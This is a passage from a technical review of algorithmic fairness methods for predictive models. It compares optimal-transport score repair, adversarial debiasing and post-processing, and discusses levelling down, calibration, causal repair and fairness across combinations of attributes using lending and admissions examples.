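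These differences often determine which method to use. For instance, a lender that is not allowed to use an applicant's group might prefer an adversary or FAUST to the basic form of score repair. Reweighing takes so little computation that developers have little reason not to try it, provided they measure the gap in the predictions afterwards.

Available software also limits developers' options. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standardized descriptions of fairness methods, lists AIF360's version of adversarial debiasing as suitable only for binary classification on tabular data, so a team that works with images would have to build its own.

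Changing the amount of repair takes almost no time once the transport map exists. Li and colleagues point out that methods acting during training usually have to retrain the model for every new level of tolerance. Learned corrections of a finished model can also be slow. Generali Lince and colleagues report that FAUST ran up to 28 times faster than FairReg, which uses stochastic optimization, and that FAUST handled 200,000 people in seconds with small batches. They also found that FRAPPÉ, which trains a correction by gradient descent without an adversary, became unstable as they tightened the fairness requirement. Its error grew, but it never reached parity.

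### Transport against an adversary

Researchers have rarely tested these methods against each other with the same data, base model and criterion. Li and colleagues come closest for transport and adversarial debiasing, which they compared on celebrity photos, chest X-rays, customer data and learned representations, with five random seeds. Their predictor and adversary were two-layer networks with 128 hidden units, and they tried six penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 and two learning rates.

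On the photos and X-rays, the adversarial method could reach low disparity only by losing a lot of accuracy. At the same accuracy, transport left much less disparity. Transport also balanced accuracy and disparity better on the customer data, especially at strict levels of fairness.

The design favors transport, however. Li and colleagues applied the adversarial method to the scores of a model they had already trained, so the adversary couldn't influence how the model processed the images, which is the main advantage of adversarial training. The representations had no outcome labels to train on, so they trained the predictor to reproduce the original representation as closely as possible while hiding the group. The experiment shows that transport corrects finished outputs better, but not that it would beat adversarial training used from the start.

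### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

In *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) tested adversaries in their usual role, during training. (Han also led *Retiring ΔDP*.) They ran 45,079 experiments on tabular, image and text data, using 14,428 GPU hours. The benchmark covers only methods that change the training process, so it includes neither transport repair nor reweighing.

Adversarial debiasing was the least predictable method. It showed no consistent trade-off between accuracy and disparity, and raising the penalty weight didn't reliably reduce the disparity, as it did for most other methods. The best overall balance of accuracy and disparity came from penalizing the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that a developer can compute directly from a batch. This method did especially well on tabular data but less well on images.

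LAFTR, which also uses an adversary, had the most stable fairness results of any method. It learns a representation from which one network reconstructs the original features while an adversary tries to guess the group. Adversarial training can therefore be stable, and the reconstruction task may help stabilize it.

The benchmark's text task was to classify comments as toxic or not, with sex and race as the sensitive attributes. On this task, changing the penalty weights affected the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions but not the parity gap.

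The benchmark also measured how much disparity varies without any fairness method. The next table shows the average and standard deviation over ten runs of ordinary training, with different data splits and random seeds. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
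| COMPAS, race | 67.1% ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| German credit, age | 75.2% ± 2.2 | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| German credit, sex | 75.4% ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| Celebrity photos ("attractive"), sex | 78.2% ± 0.4 | 52.4 ± 1.3 |
| Toxic comments, sex | 68.1% ± 0.7 | 8.2 ± 3.4 |

On the German credit data, the gap varies so much that a method with no effect could seem to halve it in a single run. Han and colleagues advise against using this dataset, or the bank marketing data, to assess fairness methods. Jiang and colleagues tested the Wasserstein penalty on four datasets, including these two.

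Comparing numbers from different papers is even riskier. Published accuracies on the Adult dataset differ by as much as 17 percentage points, partly because researchers prepare the data differently. Most fairness methods reduce accuracy by far less than that.

The benchmark avoids this problem by using the same data preparation, networks and training schedule for every method, but a shared schedule may suit some methods better than others. It trained every model with the Adam optimizer. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested two baseline methods on two image datasets and found that the choice of optimizer affected both accuracy and fairness. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave higher accuracy and smaller accuracy gaps between groups than Adam on the celebrity photos, but Adam did better on the other dataset.

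The adversarial method in the Fair Fairness Benchmark also differed from the original by Zhang and colleagues. It used gradient reversal, which trains the predictor to raise the adversary's loss, and kept the penalty weight fixed during each run. Zhang and colleagues had included a projection term and a growing penalty weight to stabilize training, so their version might have done better.

### Transport against other corrections of a trained model

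*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compares transport with several other ways to correct a trained gradient-boosting model, such as rescaling its inputs or adding a correction to its scores. It used half of each dataset for training and correction and the other half for testing. No method was best on every dataset. Transport was among the best on some, and on others all the methods performed about the same. The paper attributes transport's lead in one case to very flexible score adjustments that don't use outcomes and so can't overfit to them.

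The ranking also depended on the measures used. On Adult, an additive correction was about as good as transport when the paper plotted cross-entropy against $W_1$, but worse when it plotted AUC against the largest approval gap at any threshold. A lender that hasn't fixed its threshold and one that worries about the worst threshold could therefore reasonably prefer different methods.

### Comparing methods from the same starting point

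A fairness method can look good simply because it starts from a better model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this has distorted many comparisons with post-processing. Researchers also distort comparisons because they usually make post-processing meet the fairness criterion exactly while allowing other methods to meet it approximately.

Their remedy, "unprocessing", takes a model trained for fairness and chooses new group-specific thresholds that maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. The result shows how accurate the model's underlying scores are. A researcher can then reset the thresholds to bring every model to the same level of fairness, and compare their accuracies.

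Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models in all. The main experiments used five tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income, employment or health insurance coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people per task and four racial groups. For each task, they combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods where possible. They trained 20 algorithms, counting the four standard models on their own, each with 50 random choices of settings. Then they took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted only its group-specific thresholds.

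On every task, this one adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95 percent confidence intervals. The most accurate scores came from ordinary gradient boosting on two tasks and from gradient boosting combined with a fairness method on the other three. The combined methods may have been more accurate on those three because some of them use much more computing time. One took about ten times as long to train as gradient boosting alone.

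None of the 20 algorithms used transport, reweighing or adversarial debiasing, and the fairness criterion was equalized odds. The result still makes it more plausible that post-processing is hard to beat for demographic parity. The theorem of Gaucher and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset also support this.

The results of these comparisons can depend heavily on the set-up. For example, learned fair representations is a method that encodes the features to preserve information about the outcome but hide the group. It greatly improved parity with little loss of accuracy in tests by Zhou and Mareček, but achieved equalized odds only with a large loss of accuracy in tests by Cruz and Hardt. The studies used different datasets, base models, criteria and measures of accuracy, so either result alone would be misleading.

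Cruz and Hardt's conclusion may not hold for images and text, which they didn't test. On tabular data, gradient boosting probably estimates the true probabilities closely, which leaves little to gain from changing the training.

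## Who gains and who loses when score distributions are made equal

After full repair, the four applicants in each group from the earlier tables have scores of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the applicant in group A whose score drops from 0.6 to 0.45 loses a loan, and nobody in group B gains one. If the threshold is 0.42 instead, nobody loses a loan, and the applicant in group B whose score rises from 0.3 to 0.45 gains one.

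| Threshold | Approved before (A, B) | Approved after (A, B) | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | One in B gains |
| 0.35 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | One in A loses, one in B gains |
| 0.42 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | One in B gains |
| 0.50 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | One in A loses |
| 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | One in A loses |

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, there is a 30 percent chance that someone loses and nobody gains, a 30 percent chance that someone gains and nobody loses, and a 10 percent chance that one person gains and another loses.

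### Levelling down

In philosophy, levelling down means achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The levelling-down objection is that anyone who values only equality has to welcome such a change. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often level down by default. They imagine a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Once a hospital has improved detection for these patients as much as it can, it could still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients, which would help nobody.

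Levelling down happens because demographic parity doesn't determine the approval rate. A lender can satisfy it by approving nobody, everybody or any share in between, as long as the share is the same in each group. Developers usually choose the most accurate option. Changing decisions about borderline applicants reduces accuracy least, so usually some of them in the favored group lose approval and some in the other group gain it. With the eight applicants and a threshold of 0.5, the favored group loses without any gain to the other group.

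Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides these losses. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn. In both, the gap shrank partly because the favored group received fewer positive decisions.

Some losses are unavoidable when the supply of loans is fixed. If the lender has money for exactly four loans, it gives three to A and one to B before the repair, and two to each group afterwards. A's second applicant then loses a loan to B's third. People may object to this, but it isn't levelling down, because B's applicant gains.

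When the supply of loans isn't fixed, the lender can lower its threshold from 0.5 to 0.42 and approve the top two from each group, which makes its decisions slightly less accurate. If the original scores are true probabilities, the additional borrower from B has a 70 percent chance of defaulting, so the loan may harm the borrower as well as the lender. Levelling up is easier to defend when the benefit helps nearly everyone who gets it.

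If the lender instead moves group B onto group A's distribution, nobody's score falls, but the mean squared change in scores doubles, from 0.01125 to 0.0225. The average score also rises from 0.4 to 0.5, although no more people will repay.

The new target also protects group A only if the lender keeps its old threshold. Every full repair orders people by their rank within their own group, whatever the target, so who gets a loan depends on how many people the lender approves. A lender with money for two loans would approve the top applicant from each group under either target.

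Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates for each group instead of equal ones. For example, a lender might have to approve at least 40 percent of each group. Cutting the favored group's approvals would not help the lender meet this requirement. As they raised the minimum in a test on the Adult census data, the rate of positive decisions for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose.

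They also tried giving women the rate they would have under ordinary parity while leaving men's decisions unchanged. This was more accurate than ordinary parity but left a gap between women's and men's rates. Full levelling up removed the gap but reduced accuracy more. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a lender with limited funds may be unable to meet it without refusing loans to people who would otherwise have received them.

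Levelling down can also have a legitimate purpose. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licenses until the courts had settled the question. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them. Both places treated everyone equally, but only the county was trying to extend a right. A lender that levels down should be able to name a purpose beyond closing the gap.

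### Equal approval rates and unequal errors

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of an equally large group qualify for a loan, and the lender can tell perfectly who does. Without a parity requirement, it approves exactly those people, so its approval rates are 60 and 30 percent. With one, it must approve both groups at the same rate, which might be 45 percent. It then rejects a quarter of the qualified people in the first group. In the second, it approves everyone who qualifies, plus unqualified people who make up 15 percent of the group.

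The true positive rate is the share of qualified people who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who do.

| Approved in each group | True positives: group 1 | True positives: group 2 | False positives: group 1 | False positives: group 2 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 45% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 21% | 15% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 15% |

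The overall error is 15 percent at any approval rate between 30 and 60 percent. The approval rate only changes how the errors divide between rejections of qualified people in the first group and approvals of unqualified people in the second. Levelling down therefore has no accuracy advantage here.

No better model can remove the conflict. If both groups have true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, and a share $\pi_a$ of group $a$ qualifies, then the group's approval rate is

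$$f+(t-f)\,\pi_a.$$

The approval rates are equal only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or $t=f$. If $t=f$, qualified people are no more likely to get a loan than unqualified ones.

### The loss of calibration

After the repair, the third applicant in each group has a score of 0.45. If the original scores were true probabilities, applicants like the one in A repay 60 percent of the time and applicants like the one in B repay 30 percent of the time, so the repaired score is too low for the applicant in A and too high for the applicant in B.

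The repaired score is still correct on average. At each rank, it is the weighted average of the groups' true probabilities, so 45 percent of all people with a score of 0.45 repay. A lender that checked calibration only for the whole population would find nothing wrong.

Scores cannot satisfy both calibration within groups and strong demographic parity when the groups' repayment rates differ. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate, while strong demographic parity gives all groups the same score distribution and therefore the same average score.

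A lender that sets interest rates from repaired scores charges group A too much for its risk and group B too little. Competitors using unrepaired scores could then attract A's borrowers with lower rates. Recalibrating the scores within each group would correct the pricing, but it would also restore the original scores.

### Whether the difference is real

The case against parity is strongest when the recorded outcomes are accurate and the groups really differ, because parity then leads the lender to turn away people who would have repaid and lend to people who will probably default.

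Arguments for parity often start from doubts about the recorded outcomes. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention systems that predict health-care costs to decide which patients need extra care. Some minority patients have less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill patients from other groups, and the systems underestimate their needs. Equalized odds and calibration rely on recorded outcomes, so such errors affect both.

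In the 60 and 30 percent example, suppose that 60 percent of each group actually qualify, but the records miss half of the qualified people in the second group. The model reproduces the records perfectly. If the lender approves 45 percent of each group, the true positive rates measured against the records are 75 and 100 percent, which seems to favor the second group. The actual rates are 75 and 61 percent if the lender picks the additional 15 percent of the second group at random from people not recorded as qualified. Without the parity requirement, the actual rates would have been 100 and 50 percent.

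Parity narrows the real gap in this example, but it doesn't identify the people the records missed. The repair works better when the bias preserves the order within each group. If the records miss half of the second group's repayments at random, someone with a true probability of 0.8 gets 0.4 and someone with 0.6 gets 0.3. Moving that group onto the first group's distribution would correct these scores if both groups have the same distribution of true probabilities. If the records instead miss people in a district with no clinic, the model learns to score those people low, and they stay near the bottom of their group after the repair.

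Zehlike and colleagues take two opposing assumptions from earlier work. Under "we're all equal", any difference between the groups' scores comes from bias or other irrelevant causes. Under "what you see is what you get", the scores are accurate. The true qualities behind the scores are unobservable, so no one can tell from the data which assumption is right. Their method lets the decision-maker choose a position between the two by adjusting the amount of repair.

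But the barycenter is an odd target under the first assumption. If a model scores one group 0.2 too low, as in the earlier example, moving both groups to the middle leaves everyone's score too low.

Full repair can also hurt a group it is meant to help. Zehlike and colleagues warn that if a generally disadvantaged group scores unusually well on some measure, full repair lowers its scores. They advise checking how each group performs before choosing how much repair to apply.

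Someone may also accept the recorded outcomes as accurate and still favor parity, because they think past injustice caused the difference in outcomes between groups or that equal access to credit would reduce it. This argument is about what loans should achieve, so better measurement wouldn't settle it.

### Do equal ranks deserve equal scores?

Full repair treats people with the same rank within their groups as equally deserving. This assumption is reasonable if the groups have the same distribution of merit and the scores order each group's members correctly, but it can be wrong even when every score is accurate.

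Repair can lower accurate scores when groups differ in who applies. Suppose two populations have the same abilities, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each applicant's score equals their ability. Everyone in the first population applies, but only the more able half of the second does, and the two groups of applicants are equally large. The median applicant scores 0.5 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. Repair gives both a score of 0.625, and it lowers the score of nearly every applicant from the second group.

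Another reason is that a model may have more information about one group than about the other. Suppose group A's scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and group B's from 0.45 to 0.55, perhaps because B's members have short credit histories. Both groups average 0.5. With equal weights, repair spreads both groups' scores evenly from 0.325 to 0.675. A difference of 0.02 between two members of B grows to 0.07, while the same difference between two members of A shrinks to about 0.012. Small and possibly meaningless differences within B now matter much more for who gets a loan.

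People also object that the repair gives different scores to applicants who originally scored the same. In the example with eight applicants, one person in each group originally scores 0.6. The repair changes this score to 0.45 for the person in group A and 0.70 for the person in group B, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the first and approves the second.

Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. When the groups' distributions differ, full parity can avoid reversing the order of any two people only by giving everyone the same score. They therefore protect order and similarity only within groups. Treating similar people similarly across groups would be more ambitious, but it requires a measure of who is similar, and they point out that a trustworthy measure could replace the score.

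The best reply to the objection is that the same score can mean different things in different groups. A test score of 600 from someone who had no tutoring may indicate more ability than a 600 from someone who had a lot. But this justifies the repair only to the extent that group membership predicts such differences. If most tutored students belong to A, an untutored student in A still loses points. Group-blind repair avoids giving different scores to people with the same features, but it changes the order within groups.

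### Parity within departments or other strata

Many people would accept a gap between groups that comes from a legitimate factor. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a college with two departments. One admits 60 percent of its applicants of either sex, and the other admits 20 percent. If 80 of the men but only 20 of the women choose the first department, the college admits 52 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women.

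A college that considers the choice of department legitimate can require parity within each department instead of overall. The repair then uses ranks and quantile functions from the same department:

$$g(r,a,v)=\sum_b w_{b,v}\,Q_{b,v}\big(F_{a,v}(r)\big),$$

where $v$ is the department and $w_{b,v}$ is group $b$'s share of its applicants. In the example, the college could keep its admissions as they are.

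The result depends on which factors count as legitimate. If the college gave fewer places to the second department because women prefer it, parity within departments would hide the discrimination. Adding factors also divides the applicants into smaller groups. If the factors explain the whole gap, the requirement changes nothing.

### Removing only the unfair causes

A causal diagram can make these judgments explicit. In *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) use college admissions as their example. They treat the direct path from gender to admission as unfair, but the path through choice of department as fair with respect to the college's responsibility. To remove only the direct influence, the model scores each woman using her own qualifications and department but with the gender input set to "male".

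The correction is harder when an unfair influence passes through another feature. Chiappa and colleagues tested this on the Adult data, where the model predicts income. They treated the direct influence of sex and any influence through education as unfair. They considered the influence of sex on working hours and capital gains fair unless it passed through education.

For each woman, the method estimates the typical education of women of her age and nationality. It then subtracts this estimate from her own education and adds the difference to the estimate for comparable men. The result stands for the education she would have had as a man. The method corrects the later features in a similar way.

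This works only if the differences, or residuals, are independent of sex. In a fitted model they usually aren't, so Chiappa and colleagues added a transport penalty that pulls the men's and women's residuals towards a common distribution. The penalty reduced the distance between the distributions by 37 percent on one measure and 52 percent on another. The error rate was 18.3 percent without any correction, 19.5 percent with the correction alone and 20.6 percent with the penalty. The residuals still depended substantially on sex, so they only partly satisfied the method's assumption.

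Counterfactual fairness in its basic form treats every influence of the sensitive attribute as unfair. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) applies it to students whose coursework depends on gender, ability and chance. A prediction is counterfactually fair if changing a student's gender and redrawing the chance events, while keeping ability fixed, does not change the distribution of predictions.

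They prove that under their assumptions this is the same as demographic parity among students of equal ability. If the coursework of a woman with ability $v$ is redrawn as if she were a man, she gets the coursework of a random man with ability $v$. So her predictions keep the same distribution only if men and women with that ability have the same distribution of predictions. The best repair therefore uses the formula for departments, with ability in place of department.

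The argument relies heavily on the assumptions that ability is independent of group and that the developer can recover ability from the features and group membership. The first assumption makes the requirement stricter than ordinary parity. If the groups have the same distribution of ability, and the same distribution of predictions at each level of ability, they also have the same distribution of predictions overall. The requirement therefore offers no compromise to someone who doubts that ability is distributed equally across groups.

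In a simulation, coursework rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. Ordinary repair then matches the most able members of one group with the least able members of the other. The conditional repair avoids this, but its error was about 101 times the unrepaired model's, compared with 85 times for ordinary repair. These ratios are large because the unrepaired model had almost no error.

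Generali Lince and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of Black and white law students. They estimated ability once with an explicit causal model and once with a neural network called a variational autoencoder. All numbers in the table are relative to the unrepaired model, so 1 means no change. Both gaps are squared $W_2$ distances.

| Ability estimate and method | Error | Gap at equal ability | Overall gap |
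|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model: predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model: ordinary repair | 1.052 | 0.0880 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model: conditional repair | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder: predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder: ordinary repair | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder: conditional repair | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

When the causal model estimated ability, conditional repair nearly eliminated both the overall gap and the gap at equal ability, with about the same error as ordinary repair. When the autoencoder estimated ability, conditional repair left 77 percent of the overall gap, and ordinary repair made the gap at equal ability almost 17 times as large. The autoencoder's estimate probably differed between Black and white students, which would violate the assumption that it is independent of race. Two plausible estimates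 of ability therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether ordinary repair is fair.

The method also needs a lot of data. Ability is continuous, so the developer has to divide it into intervals and repair the scores within each one. Narrower intervals group people of more similar ability but leave fewer people in each. With the best interval width, the upper bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of people, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many people. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in the worst case.

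### Combinations of attributes

Parity by sex and parity by race don't guarantee parity for combinations of the two, a problem researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It approves 60 percent of white men and of Black women, but only 40 percent of white women and of Black men. The approval rate is still 50 percent for each sex and each race.

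The direct remedy is to treat every combination of attributes as its own group and apply the usual formula. A set of $N$ yes-or-no attributes has up to $2^N$ combinations. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40, so a sample of 10,000 people averages 250 per combination, and the rarest may have only a few.

Small groups make the repair unreliable. A repair fitted on 100 people from each of two equally large groups leaves an average gap of about 17 percentage points at the worst threshold, by the approximation used earlier. This can be missed if only the repair's overall accuracy is checked. Chzhen and colleagues bound the average error by summing terms over all pairs of groups, each weighted by the product of the two groups' shares of the population. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, the pairs that include it have a combined weight of only 2 percent, so its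 members' scores could be far from the ideal repair with little effect on the average.

### Repairing one attribute after another

*A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) proposes repairing the scores for one attribute and then repairing the result for the next. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) provides the method as a Python package. Both papers state that the order of the attributes doesn't affect the final scores.

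The theorem behind this is simple. On a line, the barycenter's quantile function is a weighted average, and an average of averages equals the overall average if the weights are right. With sex $s$ and race $r$,

$$\sum_{s,r}p_{s,r}\,Q_{s,r}=\sum_s p_s\sum_r p_{r\mid s}\,Q_{s,r}.$$

A developer can therefore reach the same target by finding the common distribution for each sex and then combining the two, or by starting with race.

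This proof combines the races separately within each sex, which requires the score distribution of every combination of race and sex. However, Hu and colleagues' repair formula departs from the proof by using only the distributions for each race as a whole and then for each sex as a whole. This avoids the need for score distributions from small groups, but the guarantee no longer covers combinations.

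Suppose that, at the lender with four groups, white men and Black women have the same score distribution, and white women and Black men share a lower one. Men and women then have the same distribution overall, and so do the two races, so neither step of the sequential repair changes any score. The gap between the two pairs of groups remains.

The unfairness measure in both papers wouldn't reveal the problem. It is the sum, over the attributes taken separately, of the largest $W_1$ distance between any group and the whole population. In the example, this sum is zero before any repair.

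The order in which attributes are handled can matter with this formula too. The last step equalizes the distributions for the last attribute, but it may disturb the parity that an earlier step achieved, especially if the attributes are correlated. Fernandes Machado and colleagues' results for US census income predictions show a small effect of this kind.

| Stage | Unfairness by ethnicity | Unfairness by sex | Sum |
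|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.437 | 0.347 | 0.783 |
| After repair for ethnicity | 0.047 | 0.338 | 0.384 |
| After repair for sex as well | 0.073 | 0.034 | 0.106 |

The second step increased unfairness with respect to ethnicity by more than half, but left it far below its original level. The order of the steps did not change the final unfairness, perhaps because sex and ethnicity are only weakly related in these data.

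An organization that corrects for one sensitive attribute before another also has to consider who loses in between. Hu and colleagues predicted the incomes of 600,041 people in ten southern and southwestern US states. Correcting for race alone lowered the average predicted income of women outside the racial minority, who were already disadvantaged by their sex. Women in the minority gained from both corrections, but more from the one for race. Adding a sex correction about one-sixth as large as the race correction kept women's average prediction constant. Full repair for both attributes reduced the summed unfairness from 0.378 to 0.019 and raised the squared error by 9 percent.

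More attributes make the task harder even when the method ignores combinations of attributes. On a dataset with 4,464 records and ten attributes, the summed unfairness after repair was still 1.05, or about 0.1 per attribute. A developer who needs parity for combinations has to estimate their score distributions somehow. Merging small combinations gives steadier estimates but can hide gaps between the groups it merges. The rarest combinations may have too little data to repair the scores or to tell whether a repair has worked.
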